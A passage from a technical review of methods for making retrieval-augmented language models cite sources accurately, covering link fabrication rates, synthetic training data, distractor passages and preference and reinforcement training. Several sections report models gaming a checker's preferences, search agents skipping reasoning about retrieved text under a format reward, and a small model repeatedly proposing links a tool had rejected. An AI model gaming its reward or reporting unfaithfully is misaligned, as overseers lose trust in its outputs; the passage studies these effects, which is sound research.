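| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Fabrication rates ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across all ten systems. The two deep research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the search models, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents in general. All ten systems also have newer successors.

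The fabrication rates that Rao and colleagues call conservative may be too high, because the archive is incomplete and any real page missing from it counts as fabricated. The share of links that don't open is more reliable. In a larger test with expert questions, that share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 17.4% in medicine.

They then gave three models a tool that reports whether a link works and let them correct their answers to 435 of the expert questions:

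| Model | Did not open, before | Dead or probably fabricated, after | Status unclear, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

The headline claim is that all three ended below 1%, but the 0.6% stated for GPT-5.1 covers only dead pages and leaves out another 1.8% of links that were probably fabricated. The unclear links were mostly behind paywalls or on sites that blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that rate applies to GPT-5.1's unclear links, nearly 5% of all its final links were bad, which is still a large improvement.

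A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case for 14 rounds. Using code to remove bad links is therefore safer than relying on the model to do it. Any replacement link also needs to be checked for whether it supports the claim, since the model may choose a page that opens but doesn't contain the claim.

Once the cited page opens, a support checker can compare it with the sentence that cites it. If the page doesn't support the sentence, the system can search for a better source, rewrite the sentence, delete it or show it with a warning. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes RARR, an early system that searches for evidence after the answer is complete and edits the unsupported parts while keeping as much of the rest as possible. Any edited sentence then needs another check.

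Deletion is simpler, but the checker's errors limit how well it works. Suppose the sources support 70 of 100 sentences, and the checker accepts 90% of supported sentences and 20% of unsupported ones. Deleting everything it rejects leaves 63 supported sentences and 6 unsupported ones. The supported share rises from 70% to 91%, but the answer loses 7 supported sentences. If one of those said that a drug is unsafe for patients with kidney disease, the shorter answer could be more dangerous than the original. Where an omission could be dangerous, a person should review rejected sentences before the system deletes them.

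### Where to start

The order below starts with measures that take little effort and with fixes for faults that would distort later tests. After each change, the builder should rerun the same questions, because a new retriever also changes which distractors the model receives.

| Order | Symptom | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citations name missing documents or dead pages | Accept only retrieved sources, and have code test every link |
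| 2 | The collection contains the answer but the passages don't | Improve the search and the splitting of documents, then try more passages |
| 3 | The passages contain the answer but the model misses it | Rerank, use fewer passages or select spans |
| 4 | The cited document is right but readers can't find the support | Require quotations and match them to the text |
| 5 | A few sentences go beyond their sources | Check support, then rewrite or delete |
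| 6 | Many sentences go beyond their sources | Select the evidence before writing |
| 7 | Answers are good but prompts are too long or expensive | Extract sentences with their identifiers, and watch the answer score as well as the citation scores |

If the model still overstates short, sufficient evidence after these changes, the builder should consider training it.

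## Fine-tuning a specialist on synthetic examples

Training a model to cite well takes hundreds of examples, each with a question, a set of passages and an answer with a correct citation for every sentence. People write such examples slowly, so Schimanski and colleagues had language models write them and used automatic filters to remove the bad ones. They then tested the tuned models on both synthetic passages and passages from real systems.

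### Generating the examples

The dataset is called SynSciQA, and Schimanski and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists more than 100 topics from finance, sustainability, physics and the social and natural sciences, such as corporate finance and dark matter.
2. GPT-4 writes 25 questions on each topic.
3. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes three passages of two to four sentences for each question. Each passage covers part of the answer and ends with an invented author, year and page number.
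4. The researchers combine the question with zero to three of its own passages and three to six random passages from other topics.
5. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answers from this prompt, with one citation at the end of each sentence.

GPT-3.5 produced about three quarters of the data. The researchers split the examples by topic, which left 2,143 for training and 539 for testing.

Training prompts without a relevant passage teach the model to abstain. Llama-2 was given only irrelevant passages for the question "How does natural selection interact with genetic drift?" Before training, it wrote a long answer with useless citations. After training, it replied that none of the sources addressed the question.

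This procedure has two weaknesses. First, it counts a passage as irrelevant because it comes from another topic, without anyone reading it to check. Some topics are closely related, so a few "irrelevant" passages may well help to answer the question. Second, the passages contain textbook science that the model already knows. The model can therefore produce the target answer by writing a sentence from memory and citing the passage that agrees, so the training may reinforce post-rationalisation. *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* (2026) avoids this second problem in a test by using documents about people, things and events that don't exist. The same method should work for training examples.

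### Filtering them

The first filter keeps only examples whose answers have a source quality of 1, which leaves 1,386 examples. The second filter requires full attributability, so every sentence must have a correct citation and pass both AttrScore checkers. This leaves 669 examples, less than a third of the original set.

Two annotators checked 300 accepted sentences by hand, and both found support for 94%. Some of their disagreements were about very small differences. For example, one passage listed the components of working capital, "namely accounts receivable, inventory, and accounts payable", and the answer said the components "include" those three. One annotator rejected the sentence because "include" suggests there may be others.

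A filter that requires every sentence to pass also favours short answers. If each sentence has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, 66% of four-sentence answers survive but only 43% of eight-sentence ones. In SynSciQA, the average answer shrank from 4.28 to 3.87 sentences after filtering, and a model tuned on the filtered data will learn to write shorter answers. Abstentions need a separate rule because they contain no citations. The attributability score doesn't apply to them, and a filtering script without such a rule could delete them all.

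### The four test sets

| Test set | Prompts | Questions and passages |
|---|---|---|
| SynSciQA | 539 | Generated like the training data, but on other topics |
| GenSearch | 106 | Everyday questions put to search engines, with text from web pages |
| ChatReport | 110 | Eleven questions about sustainability, with ten passages from a company's report |
| ClimateQA | 261 | Common questions about climate change, with passages that the ClimateQA tool retrieved |

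GenSearch comes from the 2023 search engine audit by Liu and colleagues. Schimanski and colleagues read 600 pairs of questions and sources from it, kept 276, and added irrelevant passages as before. The other two sets use the passages that the real systems retrieved. ChatReport passages often start or stop in the middle of a sentence. ClimateQA passages contain their own citations, which a model may copy instead of citing the passage itself.

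The next table gives the scores before any tuning, with source quality first and attributability second. Only attributability is available for the last two sets. All four models date from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | SynSciQA | GenSearch | ChatReport | ClimateQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 36.9 / 13.0 | 67.0 / 5.3 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 49.9 / 25.0 | 69.8 / 9.7 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
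| GPT-3.5 | 53.3 / 64.9 | 96.2 / 54.7 | 46.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4 | 62.7 / 86.3 | 99.1 / 60.3 | 61.2 | 28.0 |

### What training changed

Schimanski and colleagues tuned Zephyr and Llama-2 with QLoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the training examples and took about an hour on one graphics processor. To separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, they also trained on random samples of 669 examples from the unfiltered and once-filtered sets.

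Every version of the training improved both small models on all four test sets. When trained on the twice-filtered examples, they matched or beat GPT-4 on SynSciQA and GenSearch, and roughly matched GPT-3.5 on the passages from the two real systems. Filtering made a large difference: in one comparison using equal numbers of examples, attributability over the five epochs was 78–82% with twice-filtered data and 48–62% with unfiltered data.

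The table gives p-values for whether the second training set in each row led to higher scores than the first. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

| Comparison | Attributability | Source quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered: 669 or 2,143 examples | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Once filtered: 669 or 1,386 examples | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 669 examples: unfiltered or once filtered | 0.003 | 0.000007 |
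| 669 examples: once or twice filtered | 0.00006 | 0.13 |

These p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The test treats the scores after five epochs as five independent results, although each epoch continues from the one before. This kind of test can't give a p-value below about 0.004 when it compares five scores with five others. The much smaller values come from combining results across models and test sets, which all came from the same few training runs. Schimanski and colleagues used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, so nobody knows how much the scores would change if the training were repeated. The benefit of filtering is still believable because it appeared in most of the comparisons.

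The finding on quantity is easy to overstate because the largest training set was only about three times the size of the smallest. Training on 2,143 examples, many with faulty answers, also gives little evidence of what training on 20,000 good ones would do.

### Fitting the checker instead of the sources

The second filter and the attributability score use the same two AttrScore models. If those models are biased toward a certain kind of sentence, the filter will select such sentences, and the tuned model will learn to write them, which will raise its score.

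For example, suppose a tuned model stays closer to its sources' wording, so the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the supported sentences instead of 20%. The score rises even if the sources support no more of the answer than before.

The 94% in the hand check doesn't rule this out, because it covers only sentences that the filter accepted. The score also correlated highly with judgements by a person and by GPT-4, but that comparison included very weak untuned models, which could explain the high correlation even if the second filter made no real improvement.

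The first filter's effect is better evidence. This filter checks only which passages an answer cites and doesn't use AttrScore, yet training on its output raised attributability. At least part of the improvement from filtering therefore can't come from selecting sentences that AttrScore rates highly. How much of the second filter's gain is real remains uncertain. Schimanski and colleagues published the person's judgements of models trained on unfiltered and on twice-filtered data, so anyone could compare the two groups directly.

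### Choosing a model with synthetic questions

Schimanski and colleagues found that scores on SynSciQA, a synthetic test set, correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with scores on GenSearch, 0.93 to 0.94 with ChatReport and 0.91 to 0.94 with ClimateQA. They conclude that synthetic questions can serve as a validation set for choosing between versions of a tuned model, including which training epoch to use.

However, they calculated the correlations over all training sets and epochs together. The invented scores below show why that matters:

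| Training set | Epoch | Synthetic score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 50 | 24 |
| Unfiltered | 2 | 55 | 22 |
| Unfiltered | 3 | 60 | 20 |
| Filtered | 1 | 78 | 46 |
| Filtered | 2 | 80 | 44 |
| Filtered | 3 | 82 | 42 |

The correlation over all six rows is 0.93, and the filtered training set correctly gets the higher synthetic scores. But within each training run, the epoch with the best synthetic score has the worst real score. Someone choosing by synthetic score would pick the last row, whose real score is four points below the best. The published correlations are good evidence that synthetic scores can help choose between training sets of very different quality, but weak evidence that they can help choose between epochs. A more useful figure would be the gap in real scores between the epoch that the synthetic test selects and the best epoch.

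Something similar probably holds for comparing whole systems. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) reports that performance on its generated questions followed similar trends across different retrieval set-ups. This supports using such questions to compare designs, but not to predict how often users will get a good answer.

The choice of epoch matters because scores tended to fall as training continued. Schimanski and colleagues call this overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general skill. It affected most of their settings, but scores on synthetic data fell as much as scores on real data. The trend was also noisy. In the twice-filtered run with scores between 78 and 82%, the fourth epoch was the worst and the fifth was the best.

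All of these results come from two small models and one prompt, which asked for a single paragraph with references giving author, year and page. Schimanski and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other models and prompts, but didn't test this. A model tuned on their format might do badly with numbered passages or sentences that need two sources.

### Separating training data from test data

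When one model generates both the training and test data, a specialist may score well by learning patterns specific to that generator. Doan, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Construction and Evaluation Framework for Specialist Domains*, reduce this risk in their system, DoRA (unrelated to the fine-tuning technique of the same name). They used Claude Sonnet to write the training questions and GPT-4o to write the test questions, each from a separate set of documents. From only 40 documents on defence, they obtained about 6,600 examples of five kinds, including requests to find, explain and summarise information.

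The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data and compared it with eight other set-ups on 1,259 test questions. The tuned model was better on six measures of coverage and faithfulness, and it hallucinated less than half as often. The first version of the paper, *Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)*, reported slightly smaller improvements in April 2026, with hallucination reduced by 47% and task success up to 26% higher.

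Doan and colleagues also tested on questions that experts had written from scratch. A leaderboard entry for their paper lists a token F1 (word overlap with the expected answer) of 56.5 on the synthetic test and 31.7 on the expert-written one. The entry doesn't name the models scored, and the gap may exist only because experts phrase their answers differently. Still, a builder shouldn't expect a model to score as high on real questions as on synthetic ones, even with separate generators.

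### Starting from the evidence

SynSciQA starts with a question and ends with an answer that may not fit its passages, which is why so many examples fail the filters. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* reverses the order with a method called SynQA, which first selects sentences from Wikipedia, often by following links between articles. A model then writes a question and an answer that depend on those sentences, so the supporting evidence is known from the start. Up to three articles on similar subjects serve as distractors.

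The researchers trained Llama 1B, a very small model, on the data to find the sentences that support a finished answer. The table gives F1 scores for finding the right sentences. QuAC and CoQA contain questions from conversations, reworded here so that each stands alone.

| Model and training | SQuAD | HotpotQA | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untuned | 46.7 | 8.9 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
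| Llama 70B, untuned | 95.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 1B, models labelled the evidence afterwards | 93.0 | 54.3 | 75.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 1B, evidence selected first | 96.1 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 1B, human labels from SQuAD and HotpotQA | 98.3 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 74.8 |

Selecting the evidence first worked better than labelling it afterwards on all four datasets. The small model also beat an untuned model 70 times its size on three of them. Its large lead on HotpotQA probably comes partly from the training data, since SynQA and HotpotQA both build questions from linked Wikipedia articles.

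Scores did rise steadily here as the training set grew from 130,000 to a million examples. This is compatible with the SynSciQA result, since SynSciQA's full training set is far smaller than the smallest set in this test. The increase suggests that adding more examples becomes worthwhile once they are clean.

In a study with 12 participants, better citations also helped readers a little. Participants judged 86.4% of answers correctly when the tuned model highlighted the evidence, 84.1% with no highlights, and 77.3% with highlights from the untuned Llama 1B. Poor citations may therefore be worse than none, but with so few participants, these differences are only suggestive.

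### Training with distractors

SynSciQA uses random passages as distractors, while a real retriever returns passages that resemble the answer. Several training methods use harder distractors. RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), an early example from 2024, trains a model on questions about a specialised collection, with the useful document placed among distractors. Some training examples omit that document but keep the expected answer, so the model has to memorise part of the collection.

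Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned to answer correctly despite failed retrieval may memorise new facts and still be unable to produce them when asked. A more basic objection, for a model that must cite its evidence, is that this tuning teaches it to answer without a supporting passage. When a training example has no supporting passage, its target answer should be an abstention.

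Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, compare several methods of this kind with their own, NeuRIT, which works as follows:

1. Use about 400 questions to find the neurons (small units inside the model) that respond most to relevant passages, to irrelevant ones or to both.
2. Train only the neurons for irrelevant passages to end the response at once when no passage is useful.
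3. Train all the selected neurons, plus the three layers where those linked to irrelevant passages are most common, to summarise only the useful content of mixed passages. GPT-4.1 mini writes the example summaries.

InstructRAG trains a model to explain how the passages lead to the answer. PA-RAG adds training on preferred answers, including ones with better citations. The table shows the accuracy of versions based on Llama 3 8B, first over seven question sets and then on Natural Questions (NQ) alone.

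| Method | Average | NQ, answer in the passages | NQ, answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 60.1 | 79.2 | 20.4 |
| InstructRAG | 60.1 | 76.9 | 19.5 |
| PA-RAG | 64.2 | 86.4 | 20.3 |
| NeuRIT | 66.3 | 86.7 | 25.8 |

The last column rewards answers from memory and lucky guesses, which the method's second step is supposed to suppress, although Lee and colleagues present the column as a sign of robustness. The paper's main results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether NeuRIT improves citations.

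Training with distractors can also lower accuracy. RetRobust, an older method of this kind, averaged 56.1%, versus 59.9% for the untuned Llama-2 13B. In NeuRIT, training the model only to stop when the passages were useless lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 62.1% to 61.2%, while the complete method reached 68.5%.

Most of that gain came from the choice of layers. Accuracy was still 68.2% without training the individual neurons in the third step, but it fell to 63.7% when the researchers chose neurons and layers at random. The selected layers are at the end of the network, so a builder could first try training the last few layers without searching for neurons.

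*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) requires each distractor to differ from the right evidence in a detail that the question specifies. If the question asks about the 2018 revision of a technical standard, a page on the 2006 version is a strong distractor, because rejecting it takes careful reading, not just keyword matching.

Distractors written by a model may be recognisable by their style. *SUREON* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions on surgery, reports that generated wrong answers differed from the right ones in length, vocabulary and detail. A model can learn these differences in training and ignore the content. *SUREON* addresses this by matching the style of the wrong answers to that of the correct ones and using several models to write them. For distractor passages, the easiest solution is to use real near misses from the builder's own retriever.

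### Small specialists and current general models

The small models that Schimanski and colleagues trained matched the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Later results are mixed. SynQA's small model beat Llama 70B at finding evidence, which is a narrower task than answering a question. Doan and colleagues report that their tuned 8B model outperformed every system they compared it with, and that it kept its advantage with other retrievers. But in Choi and colleagues' reference-finding test, a tuned 4B model did worse than both GPT-5.4-mini and an untuned 31B open model.

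None of these studies compares a small tuned model with a 2026 flagship model on full answers with a citation for each sentence. The old result is a poor guide to that comparison because untuned Llama-2 often failed to cite each sentence, which was easy to correct with training, and newer models are generally better at following such instructions. Tuning therefore probably helps less now, and builders should measure the gain before paying for tuning.

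A small model that performs only slightly worse than a large one can still be the better choice. It costs less per answer, can run on a hospital's or law firm's own computers, and doesn't change when a provider releases an update. But it may need retraining when the documents or the citation format change.

### A recipe

1. Collect about 200 real questions from the field, with answers and sources checked by an expert. Use half to choose between versions and keep the other half for the final test. Run a current general model on the first half, and continue only if its errors or its cost justify training.

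2. Divide the document collection into separate parts for training and testing. Select the supporting passages first, then have a model write questions that need them. If the retriever turns out to be the main problem, use the questions to train that instead. *DRAGON* (2026) reports consistent gains in the accuracy of whole systems from retrievers trained on synthetic questions.

3. Add near misses from the retriever, passages that are wrong in one specified detail, and a few random ones. Check that none of them changes the answer, as *WinSyn* (2026) does by having a model compare answers with and without the distractor. Make several versions of each example with different distractors and the same target answer. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses this design to teach models to ignore competing instructions.

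4. In some examples, replace the supporting passages with distractors and make abstention the target. There is no agreed share for these, so try two or three. Include invented names or altered facts, so that the model can't answer from memory.

5. Have a strong model write the answers in several citation formats. Filter them for source quality and support, with a separate rule that keeps correct abstentions. Read samples of both the accepted and the rejected sentences, and compare the length of the answers before and after filtering.

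6. Start with the few hundred cleanest examples. Train for up to three epochs, save the model after each, and repeat the whole run with at least three random seeds. *ERA* (2026), a method for training models to admit what they don't know, used a single epoch on 5,000 examples.

7. Choose a version on the first half of the real questions, using a checker that played no part in the filtering. Then run the chosen version, the untuned model and the general model once on the second half, and have people judge a sample of the answers.

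Testers should count different kinds of error separately, because one kind can become more common even as the total falls. *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering* (2024) reports that tuning reduced hallucination overall but increased the number of answers that contradicted the model's input, which is a serious fault in a system that cites its sources.

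| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's score rises but human ratings don't | The model has learned the checker's preferences | Filter and evaluate with different checkers |
| Synthetic scores are high and real ones low | The training passages are too clean or too similar | Use passages from the real collection, with their flaws |
| The model rejects generated distractors but not retrieved ones | It recognises the style of generated text | Use real near misses or several writers |
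| Answers lose their qualifications and exceptions | The filter removed most long answers | Keep a fixed share of long examples |
| The model refuses answerable questions | Too many abstentions in training, or distractors that are too easy to spot | Change the mix and use harder distractors |
| Answers don't change when a fact in the passages does | Training rewarded answers from memory | Add altered facts and invented names |
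| More answers contradict their passages | Faulty target answers, or facts learned from older documents | Read the failures and correct the examples |
| Real scores fall after the first epoch | Overfitting | Stop earlier or add more varied examples |
| Citations break when the prompt changes | All the examples used one format | Train on several formats |

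## Rewarding supported answers in training

Fine-tuning on filtered examples teaches a model to imitate good answers. The filter removes the bad answers, so the model never learns what was wrong with them.

Imitation also weights every token of a target answer equally. In "Seawater expands as it warms (A)", the letter A is about one token in ten. A model that predicts the other nine well but cites the wrong passage still has a low training error. During training, the model always continues the target's text, so it gets no practice continuing sentences it wrote itself.

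### Comparisons and scores

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let Δ(y) be the change in the log-probability of answer y since training began, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. DPO then minimises:

Loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the two answers differ only in a citation, the loss depends only on that citation and the text after it. But the loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls further.

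In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule or a trained judge rates the answers the model writes, so training doesn't need pairs. The model learns from its own mistakes, but only those the score detects.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind. GopherCite wrote each answer together with a quotation, and its output was restricted so that the quotation matched the retrieved document exactly. People rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), GopherCite is an existing model, Gopher, with added reinforcement learning from such human preferences.

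Later work replaced the human raters with automatic checks. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) compared a single reward for the whole answer with separate rewards for its parts. Llama-2 still trailed ChatGPT after learning to imitate a stronger model's answers, but it matched or passed ChatGPT after further training with the separate rewards. Separate rewards worked better than the single reward in reinforcement learning, and by a larger margin in rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring answers.

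### One update with four answers

Much of the recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically as large as the model itself, and leaving it out roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). GRPO instead samples several answers to one question and compares them with each other. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gives the calculation:

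Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose a model writes four answers to the question of why sea level rises. Passage A states that seawater expands, and passage D is about floating sea ice. One scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer. The other adds half a point if the passage supports the sentence that cites it.

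| Answer | Reward, correctness only | Advantage | Reward with citation term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seawater expands as it warms (A) | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| Seawater expands as it warms (D) | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| Arctic sea ice is smallest in September (D) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Melting sea ice raises the sea level (D) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

If the reward counts only correctness, the update reinforces the wrong citation in the second answer as strongly as the right one in the first. This is consistent with Khan and Bhuyan, who did not find better citations in agents trained on correct answers. Adding the citation term gives the first answer a higher reward, but the second still has a positive advantage. That advantage would drop to zero only if the citation were worth a full point, and then a supported sentence that doesn't answer the question would score as well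 as the second answer.

The citation term also helps with questions that the model already answers correctly every time. If all four answers earn 1 point, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A citation term can still give those answers different rewards, so the model can learn from them.

### Trust-Align

Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, uses DPO. Song and colleagues built the pairs as follows:

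1. Take about 10,000 questions from the training parts of three sets: ASQA, QAMPARI (questions with lists of short answers) and ELI5 (everyday "why" and "how" questions). Keep the kinds that a model rated as hard to answer without extra information.
2. Retrieve 100 documents per question and find five that cover the expected answers as well as all 100 do.
3. Mix relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways and shuffle them, which gives about 70,000 prompts. Some contain only documents that resemble the evidence.
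4. Have GPT-4 write the preferred answer from the expected claims and their citations. If the documents are insufficient, use a standard refusal.
5. Have a fine-tuned Llama-2 7B answer all the prompts, and collect its errors as rejected answers.

Llama-2 gave 40,985 responses that contained at least one error. Song and colleagues multiplied the severity of each error by a weight, added up the results for each response, and kept the worst half, about 19,000 pairs.

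| Error | Responses | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an answerable question | 8,786 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Answers an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cites redundantly | 12,656 | 1 − citation precision | 0.34 |
| Cites sources that don't support the sentence | 9,592 | 1 − citation recall | 0.26 |
| Misses expected claims | 14,783 | 1 − correctness | 0.40 |

Each of the last three weights is one error type's share of all errors of those three types. The weights reflect how often Llama-2 made each error, not how much harm the error does, so a redundant citation counts for more than an unsupported sentence. Someone building a medical model would want the unsupported sentence to count for more.

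Trust-Align had a higher TRUST score than the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and question set. Correctness, one of the three parts of TRUST, improved in only 16 of the 27.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRONT, the main competitor to Trust-Align. FRONT trains a model to pick out supporting quotations that then guide its answer. With Llama 3 8B on ELI5, Trust-Align beat FRONT by 17.7 points, but about 86% of that lead came from the refusal part of the score. FRONT scored 17.9 for refusals, close to the 17.2 that a model would score if it never refused. On citations alone, Trust-Align led by 5.6 points.

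In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained four models to imitate example answers from Trust-Align and then trained them on its preference pairs, which makes it possible to tell how much the pairs add. Across three question sets, the second step raised the TRUST score in six of twelve cases and lowered it in the other six, with an average gain of one point. On ExpertQA, which neither step used for training, imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.1 to 53.4 and the pairs left it at 53.3, so most of the benefit there evidently came from imitating good answers rather than comparing them with bad ones.

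### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate a reward from the model's own probabilities, which needs neither a support checker nor human labels. For a statement r, the full context C and the cited text E, they add two measures:

Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Hold = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C)

Reward = log p(r | E alone) − log p(r | C without E)

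A good citation has a large drop, because the model needed the text, and a hold near zero, because the text is enough by itself. Suppose the model gives "Seawater expands as it warms" a probability of 0.9 from all the passages, 0.2 without passage A and 0.85 from passage A alone. The drop is 1.50, the hold is −0.06 and the reward for citing A is 1.45. If the model instead cites passage D, and the probability is 0.9 without D and 0.2 from D alone, the reward is −1.50.

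Duplicate passages are a problem here, as in other removal tests, because the reward favours citing every copy. If two passages contain the fact and either one is enough for a probability of 0.9, citing one of them earns a reward of 0, while citing both earns 1.50.

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a Llama model already tuned to cite individual sentences in long documents. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs less memory, using the original citations as rejected answers and the improved ones as preferred answers. The table gives the average over five sets of tasks, with GPT-4o judging the citations.

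| Version | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| After SimPO | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| After SimPO, best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

GPT-4o played no part in the reward, so this improvement can't have come from the model learning GPT-4o's preferences. The preferred citations were slightly longer than the rejected ones, however, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. Chuang and colleagues anticipated this and padded short rejected citations with random nearby sentences to remove the cue, but SimPO still lengthened citations by 27%.

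SelfCite's preferred and rejected answers contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. Training on them can therefore teach a model to cite the text it relied on, but it doesn't teach the model to rely on that text more.

### Ground-GRPO

Sim and colleagues' own method, Ground-GRPO, rewards correctness, citations and refusals in two stages. The first stage uses 300 answerable questions:

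- A response in the right format earns up to 2 points. One in the wrong format can't earn anything for its content.
- Each statement that contains an expected answer earns 0.5.
- A correct citation on such a statement adds 0.5, and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The model earns 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one.

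In the example with four answers, the content rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The correct answer with the wrong citation now gets the same advantage as a wrong answer. When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty for bad citations, the models answered nearly every question. Qwen3-8B's refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the score of a model that never refuses. But removing the penalty slightly improved the overall result for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

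The refusal reward is also weak because it depends on how closely a reply's wording matches a standard apology, with a minimum similarity of 0.85. A reply that explains which fact is missing would help the user more but would probably receive no reward.

Two-stage training beat training with the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons. Models that write out their reasoning before answering gained 11.5 TRUST points on average from Ground-GRPO, compared with 7.0 for models that answer directly. The next table compares Ground-GRPO with imitation and DPO on the Trust-Align data, using models that answer directly.

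| Training | Qwen3-8B, QAMPARI | Qwen3-8B, ELI5 | Llama 3.1 8B, QAMPARI | Llama 3.1 8B, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO only | 44.0 | 54.7 | 14.6 | 24.4 |
| Imitation | 60.8 | 43.0 | 58.1 | 44.1 |
| Imitation, then Ground-GRPO | 50.8 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.0 | 40.8 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| All three | 53.4 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone gave Qwen its best score on the explanatory questions of ELI5, but it left Llama answering every question, almost always badly. Sim and colleagues suspect that a weak model receives too few rewards to learn from, which is plausible because when all the answers in a group are equally bad, none has an advantage over the others. Starting with imitation prevented this collapse. Reversing the order lowered the score by about 15 points.

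The comparison gives imitation and DPO an advantage, because together they used about 27,000 examples, mostly based on GPT-4's answers, while Ground-GRPO used little more than a tenth as many. Still, these results give a builder little reason to add reinforcement learning if the questions have short answers that can be listed.

### Rewarding the reasoning

A reward can also apply to the steps before the answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied search agents, which alternate between reasoning, searching and reading before giving a short answer without citations. They checked whether the reasoning after each search properly used the retrieved passages. By this measure, Search-R1 was faithful in only 56% of cases on HotpotQA.

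The VERITAS training method adds a small reward for faithful reasoning to Search-R1's reward for a correct answer. A 14-billion-parameter model judges whether the reasoning is faithful. It was trained on most of a set of 27,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its labels matched one author's on 91 of 100 examples. In the version shown below, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and faithful reasoning earns 0.05. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

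| Reward | Exact answers | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| Correct answer and faithfulness, from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Correct answer first, faithfulness added later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

The second row shows that a reward can look harmless and still cause problems. An agent rewarded for format often moved straight to its next search without discussing what it had just read, and measuring accuracy didn't reveal this.

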